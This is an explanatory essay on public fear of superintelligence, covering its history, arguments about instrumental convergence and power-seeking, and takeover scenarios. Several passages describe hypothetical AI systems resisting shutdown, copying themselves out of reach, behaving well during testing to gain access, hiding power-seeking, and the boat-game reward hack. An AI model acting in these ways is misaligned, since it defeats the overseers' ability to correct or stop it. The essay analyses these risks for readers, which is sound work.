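# Public fear of artificial superintelligence and of the power it would have over people

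## What is superintelligence, and where did the fear of it come from?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual tasks. Some surveys call it "superhuman AI". Nobody is publicly known to have built it. Many people, including some who work in the industry, fear that if somebody did, humans could no longer refuse, resist or reverse what the system decided, or what its owners decided with its help. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, one of the companies trying to build superintelligence. Wang finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

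A superintelligence would outdo the best lawyers, chemists, generals and salespeople, each at their own work. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but they are not superintelligent, because they can do nothing else. General AI (also called "artificial general intelligence", or AGI) is a less demanding standard. It means a system that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do, about as well as a competent person. An AI office assistant that drafted a contract one day and taught itself the payroll software the next, without special preparation for either job, would show that kind of range.

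As of December 2026, AI is better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The strongest public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, work as agents, taking a goal, planning the steps and using software to carry them out. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. Alpöge found it with the company's model, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language for checking proofs by computer, certified it the next day. AI's results in ordinary office work are more uneven. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work, and none met the standard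 it expects of its employees on any of them. Public systems therefore fall short of superintelligence as defined above, though the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released.

### What could go wrong, and who would have the upper hand

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hitting the same targets. It never finished the race, but it scored better than human players usually did.

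Misuse is harm that people do by using AI against others. A fraudster who clones a woman's voice and calls her parents to ask for money is misusing AI. The system does what the fraudster wants, so it is not misaligned.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system. Suppose the engineers of an electricity network discover a fault in the AI that runs it, try to shut the AI down, and find that it has copied itself to computers they cannot reach. They have lost control of it, whatever it does next.

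An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The standard example of an extinction risk is the impact of a very large asteroid. A drastic loss of prospects can happen without any deaths. A future in which people lived comfortably but could never again decide anything important for themselves would count, at least for those who think self-government is a large part of what humanity has to lose.

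The boat program was misaligned but harmless, because anybody could switch it off. Misalignment becomes frightening when a system has so much power that people cannot overrule it.

In a power asymmetry, one side can impose outcomes on the other, which can neither undo them nor do the same in return. Greater intelligence doesn't create this asymmetry by itself. A chess grandmaster will beat a beginner every time, but that skill gives the grandmaster no power over the beginner's life outside the game. The more intelligent side also needs leverage, which is a means of getting its way with the other. The fear of superintelligence involves at least five kinds of leverage.

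Force is the most obvious kind of power, whether it comes from armed drones or from an attack on the computers that keep the water running. Money is another, since a system that could trade or steal well enough could pay people to do what it cannot do itself. A system could also gain power through information, by learning the other side's plans and weak points, or through persuasion, by talking a guard into opening a door. The fifth kind is indispensability, which requires no hostile act. If hospitals, banks and armies cannot function for a day without a system, the people in charge will hesitate to turn it off even if they can.

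Whoever owns the strongest AI could use any of these means of power against other people, so the same list applies to the fear of machines and to the fear of the companies or governments that own them. The writers who first imagined machines ruling people disagreed widely about which of these means would matter.

### The American government's other meaning of the word

Since autumn 2026 the word has also had an official US meaning that is very different from its usual one. On 29 September President Donald Trump signed an executive order that requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the idea to July 2025, when Trump complained that the technology was not artificial but "pure genius". He suggested "supreme intelligence"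 that December. On 19 September 2026 he put several candidates to a poll on the social network Truth Social, and three days later he announced a different name at the United Nations.

The order renames AI without redefining it. Giella reports that its drafters borrowed the definition of AI already in US law, which is a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A spam filter or a service that recommends films plausibly fits that description. The older sense of "superintelligence" remains in use, and the day after Trump's speech, Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) raised the problem that the word already meant hypothetical machines that exceed human abilities across the board.

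The legal effect is small so far. Agencies need not rewrite existing regulations and contracts, and statutes keep the old term, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for an association of privacy professionals. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" and possible changes to the statutes that now refer to AI. That deadline passed in late November.

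The new name has not replaced the old one. Giella found "Super Intelligence" on the State Department's page about an agreement on AI supply chains, along with four uses of "AI" further down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". EconoTimes' *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Push Trails 'Artificial Intelligence' Searches* (2026) reports a finding by the CNN analyst Harry Enten that Americans in all 50 states still searched Google more often for the old term. The White House has also applied the new term retroactively, listing a 2025 policy of exporting American AI technology as "The American SI Stack" on its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*.

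The renaming is related to public fear. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, describes it as part of an effort by the president and technology executives to change how people talk about AI. According to eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026), Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, thinks people in the White House are worried that a backlash against AI and data centres could stifle economic growth.

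The new name may also make later opinion polls harder to interpret. Someone who has learned from the government that "Super Intelligence" means the chatbot on their phone may tell a pollster that superintelligence doesn't worry them much, and mean only the chatbot. Conversely, a question about everyday AI that uses the new name could make respondents think of something far more powerful. Both effects are inferred, and it remains an open question whether either exists or how large it is. Polls from before September 2026 don't have this problem. With later American polls, it helps to check whether the pollster defined the term for respondents.

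### Six accounts of how machines would win

The fear is much older than the computer. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" and written by Samuel Butler, an Englishman who later became a novelist. The letter applied the reasoning of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then less than four years old, to machinery. Butler argued that machines had advanced from the lever to the steamship very quickly compared with the slow progress of plants and animals. People played the role of natural selection by keeping the useful designs and dropping the rest. They were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, which Butler thought would be to machines what intellect had been to mankind. He predicted that humans would eventually be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are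 to man".

Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly, as a farmer looks after his cattle, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their successors. They would gain the upper hand mostly by being indispensable. In the letter, no one is conquered, but more men each day spend their lives tending machines, until master and servant have changed places. Butler's remedy was to destroy every machine immediately. To anyone who objected that this was impossible, he replied that if people could no longer do without their machines, their servitude had already begun. The letter is at least half a joke, with its remarks on courtship between steam engines, but this reply is a serious argument, and it doesn't assume that machines want anything. Butler reused the material in "The Book of the Machines", a chapter of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). According to Osborne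 in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, Darwin took offence.

In the Czech writer Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), people come to depend on robots, which then revolt. The play introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. Čapek's robots are artificial people, grown from a synthetic living matter, and a company sells them everywhere as cheap workers. Governments buy them as soldiers. Humans, with nothing left to do, stop having children. By the time the robots revolt, they outnumber people, who have already armed them and handed over the work. The company's directors have only one piece of leverage, the secret formula for making robots, without which the robots will die out. They plan to trade it for their lives, but learn that one of their own party has burned it. The robots kill everybody except one man, whom they spare because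 he works with his hands as they do.

Unlike these two authors, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, put much weight on machines being cleverer than people. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk given on a BBC radio discussion programme in about 1951, he supposed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible and considered what would follow from building them. Once machine thinking had started, he thought, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he said, and he referred his listeners to *Erewhon*.

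Turing did not explain how machines would get from better thinking to control. In a separate broadcast in May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he allowed for a milder outcome in which people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at the right moments, though even then the species would feel greatly humbled. *Mocking AI Panic* recounts that newspapers had already printed lurid warnings about "electronic brains" in the 1940s, but Turing's warning came from someone who had designed such machines.

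Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, worried that machines would act too fast for people to control. His article "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", published in *Science* in 1960, discussed a draughts-playing program that had learned to beat the man who wrote it, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Such a machine can act in ways its maker did not foresee, and it may finish before people understand what it is doing. Its speed gives it the upper hand even if it has no ambition. So people had better be sure, Wiener wrote, that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This is the problem of misalignment, described decades before the word came into use for AI.

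Samuel disagreed a few months later, also in *Science*. He replied that a machine has no will of its own and that its conclusions follow from the program and data people give it. Wiener could have accepted most of this. In his account, the machine does follow its instructions, and the danger is that those instructions fail to express what people meant. Samuel's reply is a stronger argument against Butler's and Čapek's rebellious or domineering machines than against a fast, obedient machine given the wrong instructions.

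I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, made the argument that gave the modern fear its urgency. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people could. That machine could then design an even better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

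In this argument, the machine gains its advantage through a feedback loop, which adds to the fear because it might leave little time to notice and correct a mistake. Good's critics have pointed out ever since that each improvement might be harder to find than the one before, in which case the loop would slow down. Good was hopeful at the time, and his article opens with the claim that the survival of mankind depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In the late 1990s, he wrote that he suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

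For decades after that, the idea circulated mainly in science fiction and among small groups of enthusiasts. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, brought it to a wider educated readership with *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a system far enough ahead of its rivals could become impossible for anyone to challenge. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter that summer and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

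### How the idea reached the public

The release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 gave tens of millions of people their first conversation with a capable AI. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. News outlets around the world reported that the people building the technology had signed it.

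The organisers kept the text short so that people who disagreed about much else could sign it. It therefore does not describe how extinction would happen or mention superintelligence or loss of control. A scientist who mainly feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign it as readily as one who feared a machine takeover. The statement shows that many experts took the risk of extinction seriously in 2023, but it gives little indication of how they thought it might happen.

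Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They argue that developers grow a modern AI rather than design it piece by piece, adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour looks right, and so cannot know what goals it will end up pursuing. They believe a superintelligence built this way would almost certainly want something other than human welfare and would win any conflict. The middle of the book tells the story of a fictional AI that escapes from its company's computers, gets money, finds people to work for it and later releases a disease. The story includes nearly every kind of leverage an AI might have over people. Yudkowsky and Soares offer it as one illustration and say the real route would probably be one that nobody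 had thought of. That protects their conclusion from objections to any single step, but it also makes the conclusion harder to test. The book became a bestseller in the United States, and the two called for an international halt to the development of such systems.

A month later, a much broader group backed that demand. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The heads of the leading AI companies, who had signed in 2023, did not sign this time. In a short preamble, the organisers listed people becoming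 economically obsolete and losing freedom, dignity and control as concerns alongside extinction. They wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

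## Why would greater intelligence give power over people?

Greater intelligence does not give power by itself, so anyone who fears superintelligence has to explain how a machine would get from better thinking to control. Turing left that step out, and later writers have tried to supply it. Their arguments differ in detail, but most rest on four premises:

1. Humans dominate the other animals because humans are more intelligent.
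2. A system that plans, persuades and invents better than people do will gain resources and influence, partly at their expense.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and hard to reach after a shutdown, so such a system will probably seek resources and resist shutdown.
4. Past some point, people will no longer be able to reverse the result.

If all four are true, people who built a superintelligence could end up permanently under its power without anyone intending it. If the system obeyed its owners, they would hold the power instead, and its own goals would matter much less.

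The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published a more careful version of the argument in 2021. Another philosopher, David Thorstad, lists its six claims about the years up to 2070 in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026): (1) it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to build agents with the right goals than agents with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use; (4) some of the agents with the wrong goals will seek power over people in high-impact ways; (5) the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

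Carlsmith makes each of the six claims conditional on the ones before it, so modest doubts about each can make the conclusion unlikely. A reader who gave each claim an 80% chance would give the conclusion about 26% (0.8⁶). Popular accounts of the danger often start with animals, which Carlsmith's list doesn't mention.

### The gorilla problem

The best-known form of the comparison with animals is the "gorilla problem", which Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). As Campanella (2024) recounts in *Which AI Risks Matter?*, the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise, by chance, to the line that led to humans around ten million years ago. The two species still share almost 98% of their genes. Few people wish gorillas any harm, but gorillas now depend on human decisions about logging, mining and hunting,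 which they cannot influence or even understand. Russell asks whether people could keep their own independence in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

The comparison with gorillas shows that one species can lose control of its future to another without much hostility between them. It is weaker evidence that intelligence is what gives power. Gorillas had no part in designing humans, whereas people choose which machines to build, test them, and decide what to connect them to. Brains alone also can't explain human dominance. People have had roughly modern brains for some 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time they lived in small bands of hunter-gatherers that controlled very little.

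Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a similar point in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that the property at stake is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people are biologically much like ancient people but far more powerful because of knowledge, tools and technology. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, and they see the history of human dominance mainly as one of people becoming more powerful with the help of what they make.

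Someone who accepts all of this can still worry. Human knowledge built up slowly, partly because every child starts from nothing and experts die. An AI system starts with much of what people have written down, and its makers can copy whatever it learns. If accumulated knowledge gave humans their position, a machine that accumulates it faster might overtake them. This version of the argument depends more on the speed and number of machines than on how clever any one of them is.

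### What speed and copying add

A recent project gives some idea of the scale. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company published a proof that it can, under a smooth outside force. The group of AI agents that found the proof had about 10,000 members running at once, and they reached it about 88 hours after the company launched the first agents. The arithmetic is simple:

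- 10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 agent-hours.
- 880,000 hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year = about 100 years of continuous work.

A mathematician working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to put in as many hours as the agents did together. The agents started on a Tuesday and finished that Saturday, so a supervisory board that met weekly might not have met while they were working. Wiener worried about this kind of situation, in which machines finish before people understand what the machines are doing.

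The figure of 880,000 agent-hours is an upper limit, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems partway through. An agent-hour also differs from an hour of a person's time. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments language models write in) on the Navier–Stokes problem, or nearly 150,000 per agent-hour, which is roughly the length of a full novel. Much of this output was surely repetition and dead ends. A century of work done in parallel is also not equivalent to a century done in sequence, because some ideas can only come after others. In the same project, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a related question about fluids without viscosity. That is about 5,000 agent-hours, or seven months, which suggests that hard problems vary greatly in how much labour they take.

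OpenAI's staff chose the problems, gave the agents the earlier result on fluids, and passed useful insights from one group to another, although Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes the agents as working largely autonomously.

Copying can help an AI system survive as well as do more work. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, was one of the first to work out what goal-directed machines would have reason to do. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from his website, explains that a system can protect itself by spreading copies over many places, so that losing any one of them matters less. People can't protect themselves this way because they can't make copies of themselves.

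The Navier–Stokes project is good evidence that AI can do an enormous amount of thinking in a few days. It shows little about power, because the agents had none. OpenAI isolated and monitored them, and its staff could have stopped the work at any time. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to this kind of effort. A proof needs no laboratory, factory or permit, and a computer can check it, which in this case took another 17 hours. A system trying to control people would have to act in the world, where results come more slowly and other people can interfere.

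### Cortés, Pizarro and the small force that wins

Some writers answer that small groups of people have overcome such obstacles before. They often cite the Spanish conquests in the Americas. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, and two years later he held the ruins of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca, in what is now Peru, while the emperor's army was camped nearby. Each man brought down a state with millions of subjects. These writers argue that a superintelligence would have a much greater advantage over humanity than the Spaniards had over the Aztecs and the Incas.

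The Spaniards had a lot of help, however. Most of the soldiers who besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521 came from Tlaxcala and other places whose people wanted the Aztecs gone for their own reasons. A year earlier the Aztecs had driven Cortés out of the city and killed hundreds of his men in one night. Smallpox then swept through Tenochtitlan and killed many people, including the ruler who had succeeded Moctezuma. Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war between Atahualpa and his half-brother Huáscar, which had followed an epidemic that probably killed their father.

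Moreover, the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the people they conquered. They had steel, horses, guns, ocean-going ships and better information. Pizarro knew how Cortés had taken an emperor hostage, while Atahualpa had never heard of Mexico. So the conquests show what an advantage in technology and information can do. They are relevant to superintelligence only if greater intelligence would quickly produce such advantages, which is what the second premise has to establish.

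The choice of examples is also a problem, because anyone who collects only the famous victories will overestimate how often a small, well-equipped force wins. Pánfilo de Narváez led a Spanish expedition to Florida in 1528 with much the same weapons and ambitions as Cortés. About 300 men marched inland with him, and four survived.

Parts of the comparison are more convincing. Cortés won largely by finding out who hated whom and exploiting it, a skill that a persuasive AI might also have. The English East India Company later took over much of India with mostly Indian soldiers, paid largely out of Indian taxes. An AI without a body could likewise get people to act for it by paying them, deceiving them or offering them something they wanted. But Cortés depended on his allies, and he would probably have died in Mexico if the Tlaxcalans had changed sides in 1520. An AI would face the same danger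 for as long as it needed human helpers. Smallpox has no obvious counterpart, because the Spaniards brought it unintentionally, while an AI would have to make or find such a weapon deliberately.

The conquests therefore support the claim that a divided society can fall to a small force that understands its divisions, and that the winners can then remake it so thoroughly that nobody can restore it. This is a narrower claim than people usually draw from the conquests. Historians still argue about how much of this was due to the winners' skill and how much to luck and disease.

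### Intelligence is not the same as power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable without a definite limit, but they deny that capability has to turn into power. People decide what a system can access, and engineers already know many ways to limit it. Under the rule of "least privilege" in computer security, for example, each program gets only the access it needs for its task. An AI that books hospital appointments does not need to be able to send money or change prescriptions. Automatic cut-outs can stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and designers can make its actions reversible.

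They also doubt that AI would leave people with AI assistance far behind in the skills that matter most for getting power. Machines are far ahead at chess because speed matters so much there. In many other tasks, they think, the world's unpredictability limits performance, and trained people are already close to that limit. They made two testable predictions, that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, and that it will not be meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections.

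The prediction about persuasion matters because an AI that could talk anyone into anything would hardly need force or money. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in many persuasion experiments, participants give up very little by agreeing. In one set, people only had to say whether they believed a claim or, at most, give a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do anyway. Such results reveal little about whether an AI could persuade a guard to open a door at the risk of going to prison. But an AI would not need to persuade every guard. Swindlers make a living from the small proportion of people who believe them, and a system that can talk to millions of people at once can look for the few who will agree.

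The second part of their case is that a system, however quickly it thinks, has to wait for the outside world, and that people often slow it down further for good reasons. The American software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases. It had learned to look for, among other signs, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures of this kind make hospitals cautious. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because a car that learns from its mistakes on real roads can kill people. Factory owners needed nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station to get much benefit from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and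 the way people worked in them.

Self-improvement might not remove these limits. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. For example, a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years will take that long even if an AI designed the drug. This argument works well against the simplest form of Good's "intelligence explosion".

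The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI, disputes most of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It rejects the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly, that strict speed limits apply to its progress, and that people could rely on control without also getting a system's goals right. The dispute about control is perhaps the most important here. Limits on access protect people only if those in charge keep them in place, and competition gives them reasons not to. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise part of this problem. They write that if a person has to approve every decision, that person tends to become a rubber stamp, or else the system loses out to a less safe rival. They expect other kinds of oversight, regulation and the cost of accidents to fill the gap.

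They also leave military AI out of their analysis because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and needs a separate study. That limit is reasonable for an essay, but it excludes armed force, where a government might well hand control to AI to react faster than an enemy.

Electricity and self-driving cars spread slowly, which is good reason to expect AI to change hospitals, factories and governments more slowly than its test scores would suggest. But slow adoption would only delay a transfer of power, and an AI could gain some kinds of power with little new equipment. It could use existing networks to break into computers or trade on financial markets.

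### Would a machine seek power at all?

A machine that neither fears death nor enjoys power might still seek survival and power as means to another goal. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reasons that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to prevent people from turning it off, since it plays no chess when it is off. It would also benefit from more computing power, and from money to buy chess books and hire tutors. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Russell's shorter version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

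In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned this into a general thesis called instrumental convergence. Many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same things because those things help with almost any final goal. They include survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He combined this with a second thesis, orthogonality, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Greater intelligence alone would therefore not make a machine kinder, and a very intelligent machine might have no goal except calculating the digits of pi.

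Such a system might use more and more resources even if its goal were modest. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check the count, then to check the checking, and so on. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if using resources has no downside and it has nothing better to do. The example depends on both of those conditions, and on an agent that values even tiny improvements in certainty.

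Thorstad argues that the case for instrumental convergence runs together three different claims:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to reach them.
- Many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The first claim is easy to accept, but the fear depends on the third. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could not be caught, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, an AI might want more computing power without being willing to ruin humanity to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare such an AI to a state that seeks power but does not try to destroy all its competitors, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

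*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a truly intelligent machine would not have a single overriding goal. It would have to be flexible in the way people are, with many aims that it shifts between as circumstances change. This argument weakens the stories about paperclips more than the general worry that a superintelligence would seek power, since politicians and business people also have many aims and some of them still pursue power for most of their lives.

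In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the thesis mathematically. They defined the power of a position as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average across many possible goals. They then proved that, in a wide class of simplified worlds, most goals are best served by moves that keep more options open. For example, suppose a program can either switch itself off, which leads to one permanent outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its preferences among the four outcomes are random, there is a one-in-four chance that "off" is its favourite, so three-quarters of such programs will stay on. With *n* outcomes available to a program that stays on, the share is *n*/(*n* + 1).

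Thorstad accepts the mathematics but doubts that it predicts much about real machines. He imagines replacing the single "off" outcome with a large set of harmless ones, which he calls Dreamland, where the program stays forever and does things like counting sheep. If there were 97 of these and three outcomes in the outside world, the same reasoning would imply that 97% of programs end up in Dreamland. One could object that a sensible program would treat all the sheep-counting as a single outcome, but then the prediction would depend on the program's goals and not just on the number of outcomes.

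Real preferences are also not random. Thorstad can help an old lady across the street or rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but that does not make him likely to harm her, because his upbringing and moral sense shaped his values. Similarly, developers train AI systems on large amounts of human writing and select for behaviour they want. In an informal test, Thorstad told the chatbot GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

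That test is weak evidence. A chatbot's description of what it would do may not match what a far more powerful system would do, and Thorstad himself notes that a system trying to take power would be unlikely to announce its plans. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that developers who punish power-seeking whenever they notice it during training may end up rewarding systems for seeking power discreetly, because power often helps produce the results that earn a reward.

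The philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of the original idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), replying to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument and to Dmitri Gallow. Gallow agrees that some goals are widely useful but does not think seeking power is one of them. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that even an agent that likes to keep its options open might lose some by disempowering humans, since it would have fewer others to deal with.

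Tarsney imagines an agent whose goals are unknown, and counts it as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes. He proves that such an agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, and more likely under some definitions. But many pairs of positions cannot be ranked, because which one the agent would prefer depends on how easy it is to please. An agent that is easy to please mainly wants protection against a few terrible outcomes, while one that is hard to please wants the ability to bring about a few excellent ones.

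The exception is absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome would do well whatever its goals were, so Tarsney expects most agents of this kind to be tempted by such power unless they are already well off or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. In a world with many powerful actors, like today's, the usefulness of power predicts much less about what an agent will do. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, or that developers will be unable to train them not to seek power.

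This result means that the third premise depends heavily on the fourth. The prediction that a machine would seek power over people is strongest when the machine has a real chance of getting nearly all of that power.

### A lead that nobody can undo

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources big enough to give its holder complete control of the world. He had already written in *The Superintelligent Will* that the first superintelligence might be able to shape the future according to its own preferences. He used "singleton" for an agent that has no serious rivals and can set policy for the whole world by itself. People could correct a singleton's mistakes only if it let them.

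Whether a lead could become decisive depends largely on how fast the leader improves. If the abilities of the best systems doubled every month, for example, a leader three months ahead of its closest rival would always be eight times as capable. If abilities doubled only once a year, the same lead would make the leader about 19% more capable, and rivals working together could probably hold it in check. This is why Good's feedback loop matters. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe also matter, because they give rivals and governments time to catch up.

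The argument depends most on the premise that a superintelligence could gain complete control that people could not reverse, and this premise has the least support. A system that gains influence or resists shutdown is a serious problem, but people can recover if they can still reverse what it does. No one has ever gained complete control of the world. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use that lead to rule the world, although a more ruthless government might have tried. The conquests of Mexico and Peru were lasting, but they happened on one continent at a time and with a great deal of help. The premise therefore rests on reasoning about machines that do not yet exist. Bostrom himself cautioned that the presence of other superintelligences would complicate his conclusions in ways that nobody yet fully understood.

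The lack of precedent doesn't prove safety, because people would be unable to undo the first case. Tarsney remarks that even a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But the size of the danger doesn't show how likely it is, and estimates of its likelihood depend mostly on how much a person trusts the reasoning.

People could also lose the ability to reverse a decision by coming to depend on machines, as Butler expected, even if no machine gained a decisive lead. This could happen with a system that had never sought power and was only slightly better at the work than the staff it replaced, so the argument requires much weaker assumptions about intelligence and none about what the machine wants. The dependence would probably develop over years, though, which would give people more chances to keep a spare system running or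 retain staff who still knew how to do the work.

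## Who would hold the power: the machine, its owners or no one?

Writers who fear superintelligence disagree about who would have power over people. Some expect an AI system with aims of its own to take control. Others worry more about a system that obeys, because the few people who command it could rule everyone else. A newer group thinks people would lose their influence even if nobody seized power, as economies, governments and cultures stopped depending on them. These outcomes are usually called AI takeover, AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment.

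These three outcomes rest on different assumptions. A takeover requires a misaligned machine, while a coup requires an ambitious person and a machine that obeys. Gradual disempowerment requires only AI that does most work better or more cheaply than people do. So someone can have good reason to dismiss one of these outcomes and still have reason to fear another.

### A machine that takes control

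The case for expecting an AI takeover builds on the argument that a capable system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. In a typical version, a misaligned system behaves well during testing, so its developers give it more work and more access, until it can act against them and win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says that people who expect this also tend to expect something like Good's feedback loop, in which automated AI research soon makes progress much faster.

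An AI could take over without killing anyone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises work by the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. A system that locked up its opponents would dominate them. One that bought all the farmland would incapacitate people, because they could no longer get what they needed. One that made every decision shaping humanity's future would disenfranchise people, even if it kept them comfortable.

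Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, disputes the common replies that nobody would give a machine that much power and that somebody would switch it off. In *ASI existential risk*, a talk from April 2025, Nielsen (2025) points out that missiles already make life-and-death choices and that trading programs contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when American markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. The Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to launch its nuclear missiles if an attack killed its leaders. Nielsen also asks whether society could turn off Facebook if it turned out to do more harm than good, since too many people and businesses rely on it, some of them powerful.

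In these examples, people gave machines a great deal of control but kept a way to stop them. In 2010 an automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the fall in prices, which recovered most of their losses within half an hour. By most accounts, the Soviet designers left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker.

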